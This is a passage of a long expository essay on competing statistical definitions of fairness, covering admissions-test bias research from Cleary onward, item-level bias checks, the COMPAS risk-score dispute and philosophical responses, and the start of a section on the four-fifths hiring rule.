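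The industrial psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that discrimination was largely an ethical matter, but that ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence". He thought discrimination was unfair when people with equal probabilities of success in a job had unequal probabilities of getting it. He also saw that this definition was difficult to apply, because an employer can observe whether the people it hired succeeded but can only estimate an applicant's probability of success.

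T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT admission test, put a similar idea into a form that colleges could check. A college can use its past students to draw a regression line, which gives the average grade that students with each test score went on to earn:

predicted grade = a + b × test score

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions for members of that group were consistently too high or too low. A test is unbiased if the same prediction equation fits every group. This definition reflects the view that applicants with the same prospects should be treated the same, whatever their group.

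Cleary tried the definition on Black and white students at three colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. At two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the lines. At the third, in the southwest, Black students earned lower grades than their scores predicted, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. Temp (1971), in a second report called *Test Bias*, applied the method to 13 institutions. That study looked particularly for the opposite error, in which a line drawn for white students predicts lower grades than Black students earn. Reviewers of such studies found that this error was very rare.

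Researchers still use this comparison. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, treat unequal regression lines as a violation of fairness. But the comparison assumes that grades fairly measure what students achieved. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike complained in 1971 that the discussion had taken this for granted. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that if grades are more biased against Black students than the SAT is, the SAT will seem to favour them even though it is also biased against them. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, point out that some of the gap may also arise because minority students more often attended high schools whose graduates of every race do worse at college than predicted.

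Some critics wanted to stop the tests altogether. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests, which it said were used to deny people economic opportunities. Defenders of testing expected interviews to be more subjective and worried that colleges would turn to them instead.

### Three rivals to the regression line

Thorndike thought that fairness depended on how a college used the scores. He proposed that it should admit each group in proportion to the share of the group that could succeed:

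share of group admitted / share of group who would succeed = the same for every group

If half of one group and 80 per cent of another could do the work, the college should admit the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80. The value behind this rule is that each group should get places in line with what its members could achieve. To follow it, a college would usually need a different cutoff score for each group.

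Richard Darlington, also writing in 1971, wanted colleges to decide openly how much they valued admitting people from a particular group. Say a college decides that a minority student with a performance of Y is as desirable as a majority student with a performance of Y + k. Let C be 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants. The college then ranks everyone by the predicted value of

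Y − kC

In Darlington's formula, the college chooses k to reflect its own social values. If k is zero, the college has no reason to favour either group and selects on predicted performance.

Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, considered the position of an applicant who could succeed. Such people can't all get places, but she thought their chances shouldn't depend on their group. If X is the test score, her requirement is

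Pr(X above the group's cutoff | Y above the pass mark) = the same for every group

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula compares only applicants who would reach the pass mark. The councillor from the south wanted this from the electricians' college. Cole called it the *equal opportunity* model, and computer scientists gave the same formula a similar name in 2016.

Cole also argued that the college should bear the consequences of using a poor test. If a test predicts performance poorly in one group, the predicted grades of that group's members bunch around the group's average, so few of them reach a high cutoff, even if many could do the work. Under the regression rule, these applicants lose places because the college failed to find a good predictor. In one of her hypothetical cases, the college would admit nobody from the minority group, although 15.9 per cent of its members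 could succeed. Under Cole's rule, the college has to make up for a poor test by admitting more of the group, which also gives the college a reason to find a better test.

### Four fair ways to fill 100 places

Cole compared the definitions in five imaginary cases. Case B is the most useful because one regression line fits both groups, so Cleary would have found nothing wrong with the test. It has 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places.

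The minority group's average is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) below the majority group's on the test, but only half a standard deviation below it in later performance. The correlation between test scores and performance is 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. About 31 per cent of minority applicants (31 people) and 50 per cent of majority applicants (200 people) would succeed.

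Under the regression rule, the college admits the 100 people with the highest predictions. Because the groups have the same regression line, these are also the 100 people with the highest scores, so the college can use a single cutoff of 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the majority group's average score. It admits 4.5 per cent of the minority group and 23.9 per cent of the majority group, or about 4 and 96 people. Everyone it admits has at least a 66 per cent chance of success.

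For Thorndike's rule, the ratio of the success rates is 0.3085 / 0.5 = 0.617. If p is the share of the majority group that the college admits, then the minority share has to be 0.617p, and the two groups have to fill the places:

(100 × 0.617p) + 400p = 100

This gives p = 21.6 per cent for the majority group and 13.3 per cent for the minority group, after some rounding.

Cole's own rule has no such shortcut, so she used printed tables of probabilities to try pairs of cutoffs until the places were full and capable people in both groups had the same chance of admission. That chance was 32 per cent, and the college admitted 16.4 per cent of the minority group and about 21 per cent of the majority group.

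With Darlington's formula and k = 0.5, a majority applicant must score one point higher than a minority applicant to rank equally. The groups' average scores also differ by one point, so the college admits 20 per cent of each group.

The last two columns of the table follow from the same assumptions and give the share of capable applicants who get in.

| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority admitted | Majority admitted | Capable minority admitted | Capable majority admitted |
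|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | about 10% | about 37% |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | about 27% | about 34% |
| Equal opportunity | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | about 21% | 32% | 32% |
| Darlington, k = 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% | about 38% | about 31% |

All four answers use the same applicants, scores and predictions. They differ because the test is imperfect. The gap between the groups is twice as large in test scores as in later performance, so a college that selects purely on scores admits fewer minority students than their later success would suggest. A supporter of Cleary can reply that this does no injustice to any individual. Two applicants who both score 0.5, one from each group, have the same chance of success, about 61 per cent, but under the other three rules the college admits the minority applicant and rejects the majority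 one. A supporter of Cole can answer, just as accurately, that under the regression rule a capable minority applicant has about a one in ten chance of admission, against more than one in three for a capable majority applicant.

The choice of rule matters a great deal to applicants but changes the college's results surprisingly little. On these assumptions, about 76 of the 100 people it admits would succeed under the regression rule, 75 under equal opportunity and 74 under Darlington's. Cole found larger differences in some of her other cases, the largest being a fall in the success rate from 88 to 81 per cent.

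Cole's equal opportunity rule also has a drawback. About 78 per cent of the majority students it admits would succeed, but only about 61 per cent of the minority students it admits would. In 1973 Robert Linn described, without recommending it, a measure that requires these two figures to be equal. This measure is predictive parity, which the director of the electricians' course relied on, and Cole's rule does not satisfy it here.

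Darlington showed that better arithmetic would not remove the conflict. He restated the definitions as limits on how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership, the value he used in his own graph, and a correlation of 0.5 with test scores, as in Case B. If all of these follow the usual bell curves, the permitted correlation between scores and group is:

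- 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 under Cleary's definition
- 0.2 under Thorndike's
- 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if group membership must make no difference to scores among people who perform equally well
- 0 if scores must be unrelated to group membership

The definitions conflict more when the test predicts performance less accurately. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.25, the first figure rises to 0.8 and the third falls to 0.05. Darlington proved that the first three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Thorndike's figure always lies between the other two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

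### Stating the value judgment

Darlington concluded that researchers should stop looking for "cultural fairness" in the statistics and speak of "cultural optimality" instead, with policymakers deciding how to balance accuracy against other aims. Case B supports him. The groups share a regression line, so each rule amounts to a choice of k: 0 for the regression rule, about 0.34 for Thorndike's, about 0.42 for equal opportunity and 0.5 for Darlington's own example. A college that adopts one of the first three has chosen a value for k without having to say so. Cole objected that a college which starts by favouring a group may pay too little attention to whether the people it admits will fail. That is a reason to choose k carefully, but the college still has to choose it.

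By 1976 the subject filled a whole issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the converse of Cole's requirement, that applicants who would fail should have equal chances of rejection. They thought a college could meet both requirements only in unusual circumstances, because they believed the groups would need equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in this reasoning. In Case B the base rates are 31 and 50 per cent, yet the equal opportunity cutoffs come very close to meeting both requirements, because the college rejects about 91 per cent of the applicants in each group who would fail.

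Petersen and Novick objected more broadly that rules based on equality between groups could justify the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted colleges to maximise *expected utility* instead. A college would give a value to each possible result, such as admitting a student who succeeds or one who fails, multiply each value by the probability of that result, and choose the applicants with the highest totals. The college could give extra value to reducing disadvantage.

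This makes the trade-off in a policy easier to see. Suppose, for simplicity, that only successes count. Under Darlington's cutoffs in Case B, the last minority applicant admitted has about a 46 per cent chance of success, and the last majority applicant about 69 per cent. A college would choose these cutoffs only if it valued a minority student's success about one and a half times as much as a majority student's. People can argue about that number directly, but they can't get the right number from the calculation, and someone who thinks equal treatment is a right may refuse to trade it against anything.

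John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, also in 1976, traced the disagreement to three ethical positions:

- *Unqualified individualism*: select the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race.
- *Qualified individualism*: select on predicted performance, but never use race or sex to predict it.
- *Quotas*: give each group its proportional share of places.

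The two kinds of individualist agree about Case B, because knowing an applicant's group adds nothing to the prediction, but they would disagree about Cleary's southwestern college. An unqualified individualist would predict lower grades for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same score, and so would require higher scores from Black applicants. A qualified individualist would refuse to do this, even though the predictions would be less accurate. More data wouldn't settle their disagreement, and both would reject the quota. Hunter and Schmidt conceded that they couldn't agree on a definition of fairness themselves.

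Research on formulas for fair selection then largely stopped. In 2001 Cole called this research "ultimately disappointing". Researchers had found no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair, no statistic that could settle whether a single question was fair, and no technical solution to the wider problem. She added that the profession and the public often had different views of fairness.

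Each formula captured the value its author had stated, and anyone could check the arithmetic. The lack of a shared theory is therefore no reason to call the formulas mismeasurements, even though her verdict seems to support the strong conclusion that measurement needs such a theory. A shared theory would have given colleges a reason to choose one value over another that people with a different value would accept. The lack of that reason explains why the profession recommended no single formula.

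### Checking one question at a time

Testing continued, and its researchers concentrated on the narrower problem of biased questions, which some of them had been studying since the 1960s. This work was about the content of tests, not their use. Flaugher (1973) had already distinguished the two in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, pointing out that a college could use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly.

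The obvious way to find a biased question is to see whether one group gets it right more often. But as *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* explains, this works only if the groups have the same spread of ability. *Differential item functioning*, or DIF, avoids the problem by comparing people of equal ability. A question has no DIF if

Pr(correct answer | ability, group) = Pr(correct answer | ability)

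Suppose the electricians' college looks back at 500 northern and 500 southern applicants. Among the northerners, 200 had low total scores and 300 had high ones. Among the southerners, 300 had low scores and 200 had high ones. One question asked about electrical resistance and another about the wiring of a sailing boat. The table shows the share who answered each correctly.

| Question | Low scorers, north | Low scorers, south | High scorers, north | High scorers, south | Everyone, north | Everyone, south |
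|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 64% | 56% |
| Sailing boat | 50% | 30% | 85% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Northerners did better overall on both questions. On the resistance question, the gap disappears when the college compares people with similar scores, so that question has no DIF. On the boat question, a gap of 20 points remains at both score levels, perhaps because the north has a harbour. A test designer would look for the cause and probably drop the question, since electricians don't need to know about boats.

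The director and the councillor could both support that decision for their own reasons, as with the leaked test paper. This is another incompletely theorised agreement, and it is useful in practice. *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026) describes DIF as still widely used.

However, the method is partly circular. Nobody can observe ability, so designers usually match people by their total score on the test they are checking. William Angoff of ETS called this unsatisfactory in 1987, in a passage reproduced in FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT*. If every question gave northerners the same unfair advantage, their total scores would rise and no question would stand out. Designers can use DIF to find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, but they need other evidence that the rest is sound.

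The councillor's complaint can still apply to a test made entirely of good questions. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) proved that when two groups differ in average ability and face the same cutoff, a test that treats equally able people alike will generally not be equally accurate for both groups. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected and generalised the result.

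The college's original figures could have arisen this way. Suppose 90 per cent of clearly capable applicants pass the test, and 40 per cent of those who are only just capable, wherever they live. Of the 30 capable northerners, 6 are borderline and 24 are clearly capable. Of the 20 capable southerners, 12 are borderline and 8 are clearly capable. On average the college will then reject

- (6 × 0.6) + (24 × 0.1) = 6 capable northerners, or 20 per cent
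- (12 × 0.6) + (8 × 0.1) = 8 capable southerners, or 40 per cent

These numbers match the councillor's exactly, and they can arise even if no question on the test is biased, because more southerners are close to the cutoff, where mistakes are common. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to people who score near the cutoff, which would reduce mistakes there and narrow the gap without removing it. They doubt that anyone can define fair test use unambiguously.

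Their article also reports Roger Millsap's proof that when groups differ in ability, a test that measures ability in the same way in both will almost always produce unequal regression lines. So a test designer who uses DIF to remove every biased question may create a test that is biased by Cleary's definition. Borsboom and colleagues would give up that definition, because under it a test could count as unbiased even though equally able people from different groups could expect different scores.

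### What the profession now asks of a test

The main American rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish together. According to *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006), the 1999 edition was the first with a chapter on fairness. That edition also used Cleary's definition of bias, even though that definition conflicts with the thinking behind differential item functioning (DIF).

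According to *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), the 2014 edition defines fairness more broadly, as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing contexts", so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. A fair test should measure the same construct in everyone who takes it, and nobody should gain or lose because of something irrelevant to that construct. Designers should consider fairness at every stage, from writing questions to interpreting scores. For example, a dyslexic applicant might get extra time if the test isn't meant to measure reading speed.

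This definition makes fairness largely a matter of validity, which designers can investigate by stating what the test should measure and then looking for anything else that affects the scores. Camilli notes that statistical methods rarely detect questions that some test takers find offensive, so people have to read the questions as well.

The change brought some progress. The sailing-boat question was a real defect, and southerners are better off without it whichever theory of fairness is true. The formulas for fair selection would not have found it, because they dealt with total scores rather than single questions. But the profession made this progress partly by turning to a different problem. The formulas were about who should get a place, and a college cannot use DIF or the 2014 definition to decide whether 4 or 20 of its 100 places should go to minority students.

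The lack of an agreed definition still troubles some testing specialists. One of them, in the Center for Assessment's *Fairness in Educational Testing*, wonders how people can ever agree on whether a test is fair without one, but thinks the profession can still support fairer practices. The statistician Howard Wainer, quoted by Borsboom and colleagues, distinguished between two uses of tests. When a doctor or teacher uses a test to find out what someone needs, it is a measurement, and accuracy should come first. When a college uses one to award scarce places, it is a contest, and two people with the same score should have the same claim. This distinction explains why information about someone's background might be welcome in a diagnosis and resented in admissions. Wainer also takes a side, because his view of contests conflicts with the equal opportunity rule in Case B, which would give two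 people with the same score different results.

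## COMPAS: two measures of fairness for one risk score

In 2016 people began to argue about selection formulas again, this time over a score that helps courts decide whom to keep in jail. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and courts in many parts of the United States consult it when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news investigation that started the dispute, reported that Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, based its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None of the questions was about race, and Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

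Northpointe labelled COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. Its reporters matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets, and they classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

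| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that were correct | 63% | 59% |

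ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to get a low-risk label. Northpointe answered that July by pointing to the bottom row, which shows that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. This property is called predictive parity. Northpointe thought error rates were of no practical use to people working in the courts, because calculating them requires knowing who reoffended, and a judge knows only a defendant's score. Flores and colleagues, who also defended COMPAS, showed that it was roughly calibrated too, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

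*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica's data set included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This changed the share of correct labels but hardly affected the two error rates, because one covers only people who reoffended and the other only people who did not. Both sides could accept the correction, since counting defendants properly requires no view about fairness, but it did not settle their main disagreement.

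### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score with predictive parity could not have had equal error rates in Broward County. Two imaginary groups of 1,000 people each can illustrate her reasoning. In the first, 500 people will reoffend, and in the second, 300 will. Suppose that in each group the score misses 40 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the higher-risk labels are correct.

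In the first group, 300 of the 500 reoffenders get the label. Reoffenders have to make up 60 per cent of everyone who gets it, so 500 people get it in total and 200 of them are false positives. Those 200 are 40 per cent of the 500 people who will not reoffend. In the second group, 180 of the 300 reoffenders get the label, so 300 people get it in total and 120 of them are false positives. Those 120 are about 17 per cent of the 700 people who will not reoffend.

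The same steps work for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of higher-risk labels that are correct. As a share of the group, the correct labels come to p × (1 − FNR) and the incorrect ones to (1 − p) × FPR. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect labels for each correct one, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

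and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rates for the two groups are 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40 and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17. If the groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but lowering the first group's rate to 17 per cent while keeping the labels equally reliable for both groups would mean missing 74 per cent of the first group's reoffenders. If the false positive and false negative rates were instead 40 per cent in both groups, 60 per cent of the "higher risk" labels would be correct in the first group and only 39 per cent in the second. A judge would then need to know a defendant's group to tell how reliable the label was.

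Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of reoffenders, so the average score equals the base rate:

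px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore (1 − p)y = p(1 − x)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, both equations can hold only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning the score predicts perfectly. A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two conditions is nearly true. Their result applies to any way of arriving at a score, including a judge's own estimates.

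These proofs don't show which measure of fairness to use. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they are not recommending any of the conditions, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Darlington made much the same point about admission tests in 1971. The proofs also don't show that the gap in Broward County had to be as large as it was. If COMPAS had missed 28 per cent of white reoffenders, as it did Black ones, and 59 per cent of its higher-risk labels for white defendants had still been correct, the white false positive rate would have been 32 per cent by Chouldechova's equation. The gap between the groups would have been about 13 points instead of 21, but only because more white defendants would have been false positives, which critics of the gap may not have wanted.

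The proofs rule out fairness only if fairness requires all the conditions at once. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, called it "mistaking the map for the territory" to conclude from the proofs that fairness is impossible.

### What an arrest record can stand for

Jacobs and Wallach use COMPAS as their main example of people arguing about formulas when they disagree about values. On their reading, Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one, and ProPublica wanted the two groups to bear similar burdens from the court's mistakes. This seems largely right. ProPublica had reported that higher-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups, and Northpointe did not deny that the error rates differed but said they were bound to.

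But part of the disagreement is about facts. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision ought to depend on, the *construct space*, from the records used in their place, the *observed space*. A parole board might care about someone's propensity to commit crime but have only their age and their family's criminal history on file. The paper defines fairness as individual fairness in the construct space, so anyone who claims a procedure is fair has to assume something about qualities nobody can observe.

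Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the records accurately represent people's real qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities or tendencies for the task in question, so any large gap in the records must come from bias. Friedler and colleagues think virtually every method for making algorithms fair relies on assumptions of this kind, usually unstated.

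ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by new arrests, which are an imperfect guide to it. If Broward's police arrested Black residents more readily than white residents for the same behaviour, some of the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives had reoffended, and the real gap in base rates was smaller than 12 points. Both sides' figures would then be wrong, whichever measure of fairness was used.

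Someone who believes that "we're all equal" would look at a third measure, equal selection rates. COMPAS labelled 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants higher-risk. Neither side argued that these figures should match, and Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are hard to justify when the aim is to predict crime. Someone could also believe that the groups really do reoffend at different rates because society has treated them differently, a position that fits neither assumption well. That person could trust the records and still object to how courts use them.

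### Ten criteria and two rooms of coins

Argument might settle some of the dispute, even if the rest is about values. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) listed eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness and looked for an obviously fair prediction that failed them.

He imagined giving everyone a coin at random. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and someone has to predict whose coins will land heads. The best method is to read the label, use it as the score, and predict heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, these are the results:

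| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictions of tails that are correct | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

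None of the measures in the lower six rows is equal between the rooms, even though the base rates are the same. Mistakes are more common in room B because its coins are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict. Yet the predictor ignored the rooms, used the only relevant information, and could not have done better. Hedden concludes that equality on these measures cannot be a necessary condition of fairness. Calibration is the one criterion the method cannot violate, because a label of 0.6 means the same chance in either room. He also argues directly for calibration, on the grounds that without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups.

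This does not vindicate Northpointe, because its own measure, predictive parity, fails along with ProPublica's, leaving only the calibration defence. Hedden also limits his conclusion to predictions, and accepts that a court may use a fair prediction unfairly. He doubts that calibration is enough to make a prediction fair, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something else is wrong.

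The coin case is persuasive because people can agree that the predictions are fair without agreeing on why. It makes it hard to claim that unequal error rates always constitute unfairness. Its relevance to courts is more doubtful, and Hedden's critics have focused on that.

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied in 2022, in work that one of them summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that a coin's label describes that coin, while a person's risk score usually reflects what other, similar people have done. They think that predictions based on other people may have to meet further conditions. Lazar and Stone (2023), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Their reasons depend on the history of a particular society,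 so they are not claiming that accuracy must be equal in every imaginable case. Hedden could accept much of this and say that the injustice lies in the society and not in the prediction. He and the others would then disagree about what is being judged as fair or unfair.

Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar comparison with discrimination in the job market and would allow some violations of calibration. The claim about hiring is open to question. If women whom an interviewer rated 7 out of 10 went on to do better work than men with the same rating, the women would seem to have a complaint,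 much like the one Cleary's definition of test bias was meant to detect.

Lily Hu's objection (2025) is harder to answer. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect score could be calibrated for all of them, so a score calibrated by race still means different things for different people. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but 61 per cent of the men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. By Hedden's reasoning, a woman with a high score could complain that it was weaker evidence that she would reoffend than the same score was for a man. A defender of calibration therefore has to say which groups matter, and the scores don't determine that.

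Some philosophers have proposed new criteria instead. Benjamin Eva (2022) would require each group's average score to match its base rate. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, would compare only people who are alike in every respect except the one at issue, such as race. Groups matched this way should have similar base rates, so predictive parity and equal error rates need not conflict. But matching assumes that race can be separated from everything that goes with it, and Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories cannot be separated so neatly. If being Black in America partly consists in living under heavier policing, a white defendant does not match a Black defendant with the same record.

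### From the score to the decision

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the view that assessing these tools requires an agreement about fairness that people do not have. She still defends a measure and gives her reasons for it, which is all that the weak version of the argument requires, though her starting point sounds like the strong version.

Her main point is that the two sides in 2016 were answering different questions. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. She thinks fairness is usually about how people act, and that error rates are more relevant to that. When a court chooses a cutoff, it decides how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and it should weigh those two mistakes the same way for everybody. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward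 County it was 45/28, or about 1.6, for Black defendants and 23/48, or about 0.5, for white defendants. It looks as if the court were being more lenient towards white defendants.

Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score adds to an earlier injustice. She does not claim that it proves unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In Hedden's rooms the ratios are 3 and 1, even though nobody there has been cautious or lenient. Her preferred remedy is greater accuracy, even if the software has to use race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a program given a defendant's race could take this into account. She thinks American law allows more use of race of this kind than designers assume.

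Belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests, because what a judge ought to believe about two defendants affects what the judge ought to do with them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score meant different risks for different groups, a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with that score differently. Still, Hellman is right that the figures cannot be judged apart from their use. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone with a higher-risk label a longer penalty. If the penalties were 12 months and 6 months, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average 6 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 1.3, months more than white defendants. Sandra Mayson and David Grant observe that the same errors would not seem unfair to Black defendants if a high score led to helpful services instead of jail.

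In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that researchers made the dilemma look worse than it is by studying one decision in isolation. He considers a perfect risk score, which would have predictive parity and make no errors in either group. But on ProPublica's figures, a court using it to jail everyone expected to reoffend would detain 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones. Green believes that past and present discrimination has put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, and that such a court would in effect punish them for it.

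He proposes that governments reduce the inequalities that make the base rates differ, and that they limit the harm a bad score does. The second reform matters because detention before trial takes away people's freedom, makes a conviction more likely and harms their chances of work afterwards. If courts detained fewer people, less would depend on which fairness measure they preferred.

This is a good reason to question the use of the score, but it only partly avoids the conflict between the two measures. They would still conflict as long as base rates differed, and a court that kept using scores in the meantime would have to decide which errors to tolerate. Green's approach also requires more theory, because it relies on the view that equality means ending social hierarchies, which many of the people who run courts would dispute.

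### Whether the theories came first

The record suggests that ProPublica and Northpointe each chose a measure of fairness without first settling what a court owes to defendants. ProPublica explained at length why it studied Broward County and why it counted arrests over two years, but it treated unequal error rates as bias without arguing that they were. It took the method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, which covered 532 men in a work-release programme. It also tried other comparisons. In one, the chance that COMPAS would rank a reoffender above someone who did not reoffend was 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants.

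Northpointe's choice of criterion was also convenient. Green notes that machine-learning models usually satisfy such criteria by default, so a company can often meet them without considering fairness.

Each side gave reasons for its measure once it had to defend itself. Northpointe appealed to what court staff could use. ProPublica replied with the perspective of a defendant whom the software has wrongly classed as dangerous. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's, and the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that due process exists to protect people from false accusation. ProPublica had already raised this concern in *Machine Bias*, which criticized the formula for falsely flagging Black defendants. But the two sides' reasons expressed sympathy for court staff or defendants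 more than a theory of fairness. Philosophers and lawyers did most of the work of developing such theories over the next decade, and the Stanford Encyclopedia still finds "a hole at its very center" in a literature whose contributors rarely explain what they think fairness requires.

The order matters because the finished theories do not support the original measures very well. Hedden's idea that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone is close to Northpointe's, but it leads him to reject predictive parity and keep calibration. Hellman shares ProPublica's concern for people whom a court treats wrongly, but she treats unequal error rates only as a warning sign. If the wrong is jailing harmless people, ProPublica's false positives do not measure it directly, because they count labels rather than detentions. Detentions can differ from labels because judges can override recommendations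 based on risk scores. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. An investigator who started from Citron's principle would have needed to record the judges' decisions.

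## The four-fifths rule in American hiring law

Since 1978, American employment law has relied on counting decisions rather than labels. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies compare the share of applicants an employer hires from each group, and look more closely if one group's share is less than four-fifths of another's. Nobody derived that fraction from a theory of fairness, but people with opposed views of discrimination worked with it for more than 40 years. The rule is probably the best practical evidence that people can measure unfairness without first agreeing on what it is.

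### Disparate impact

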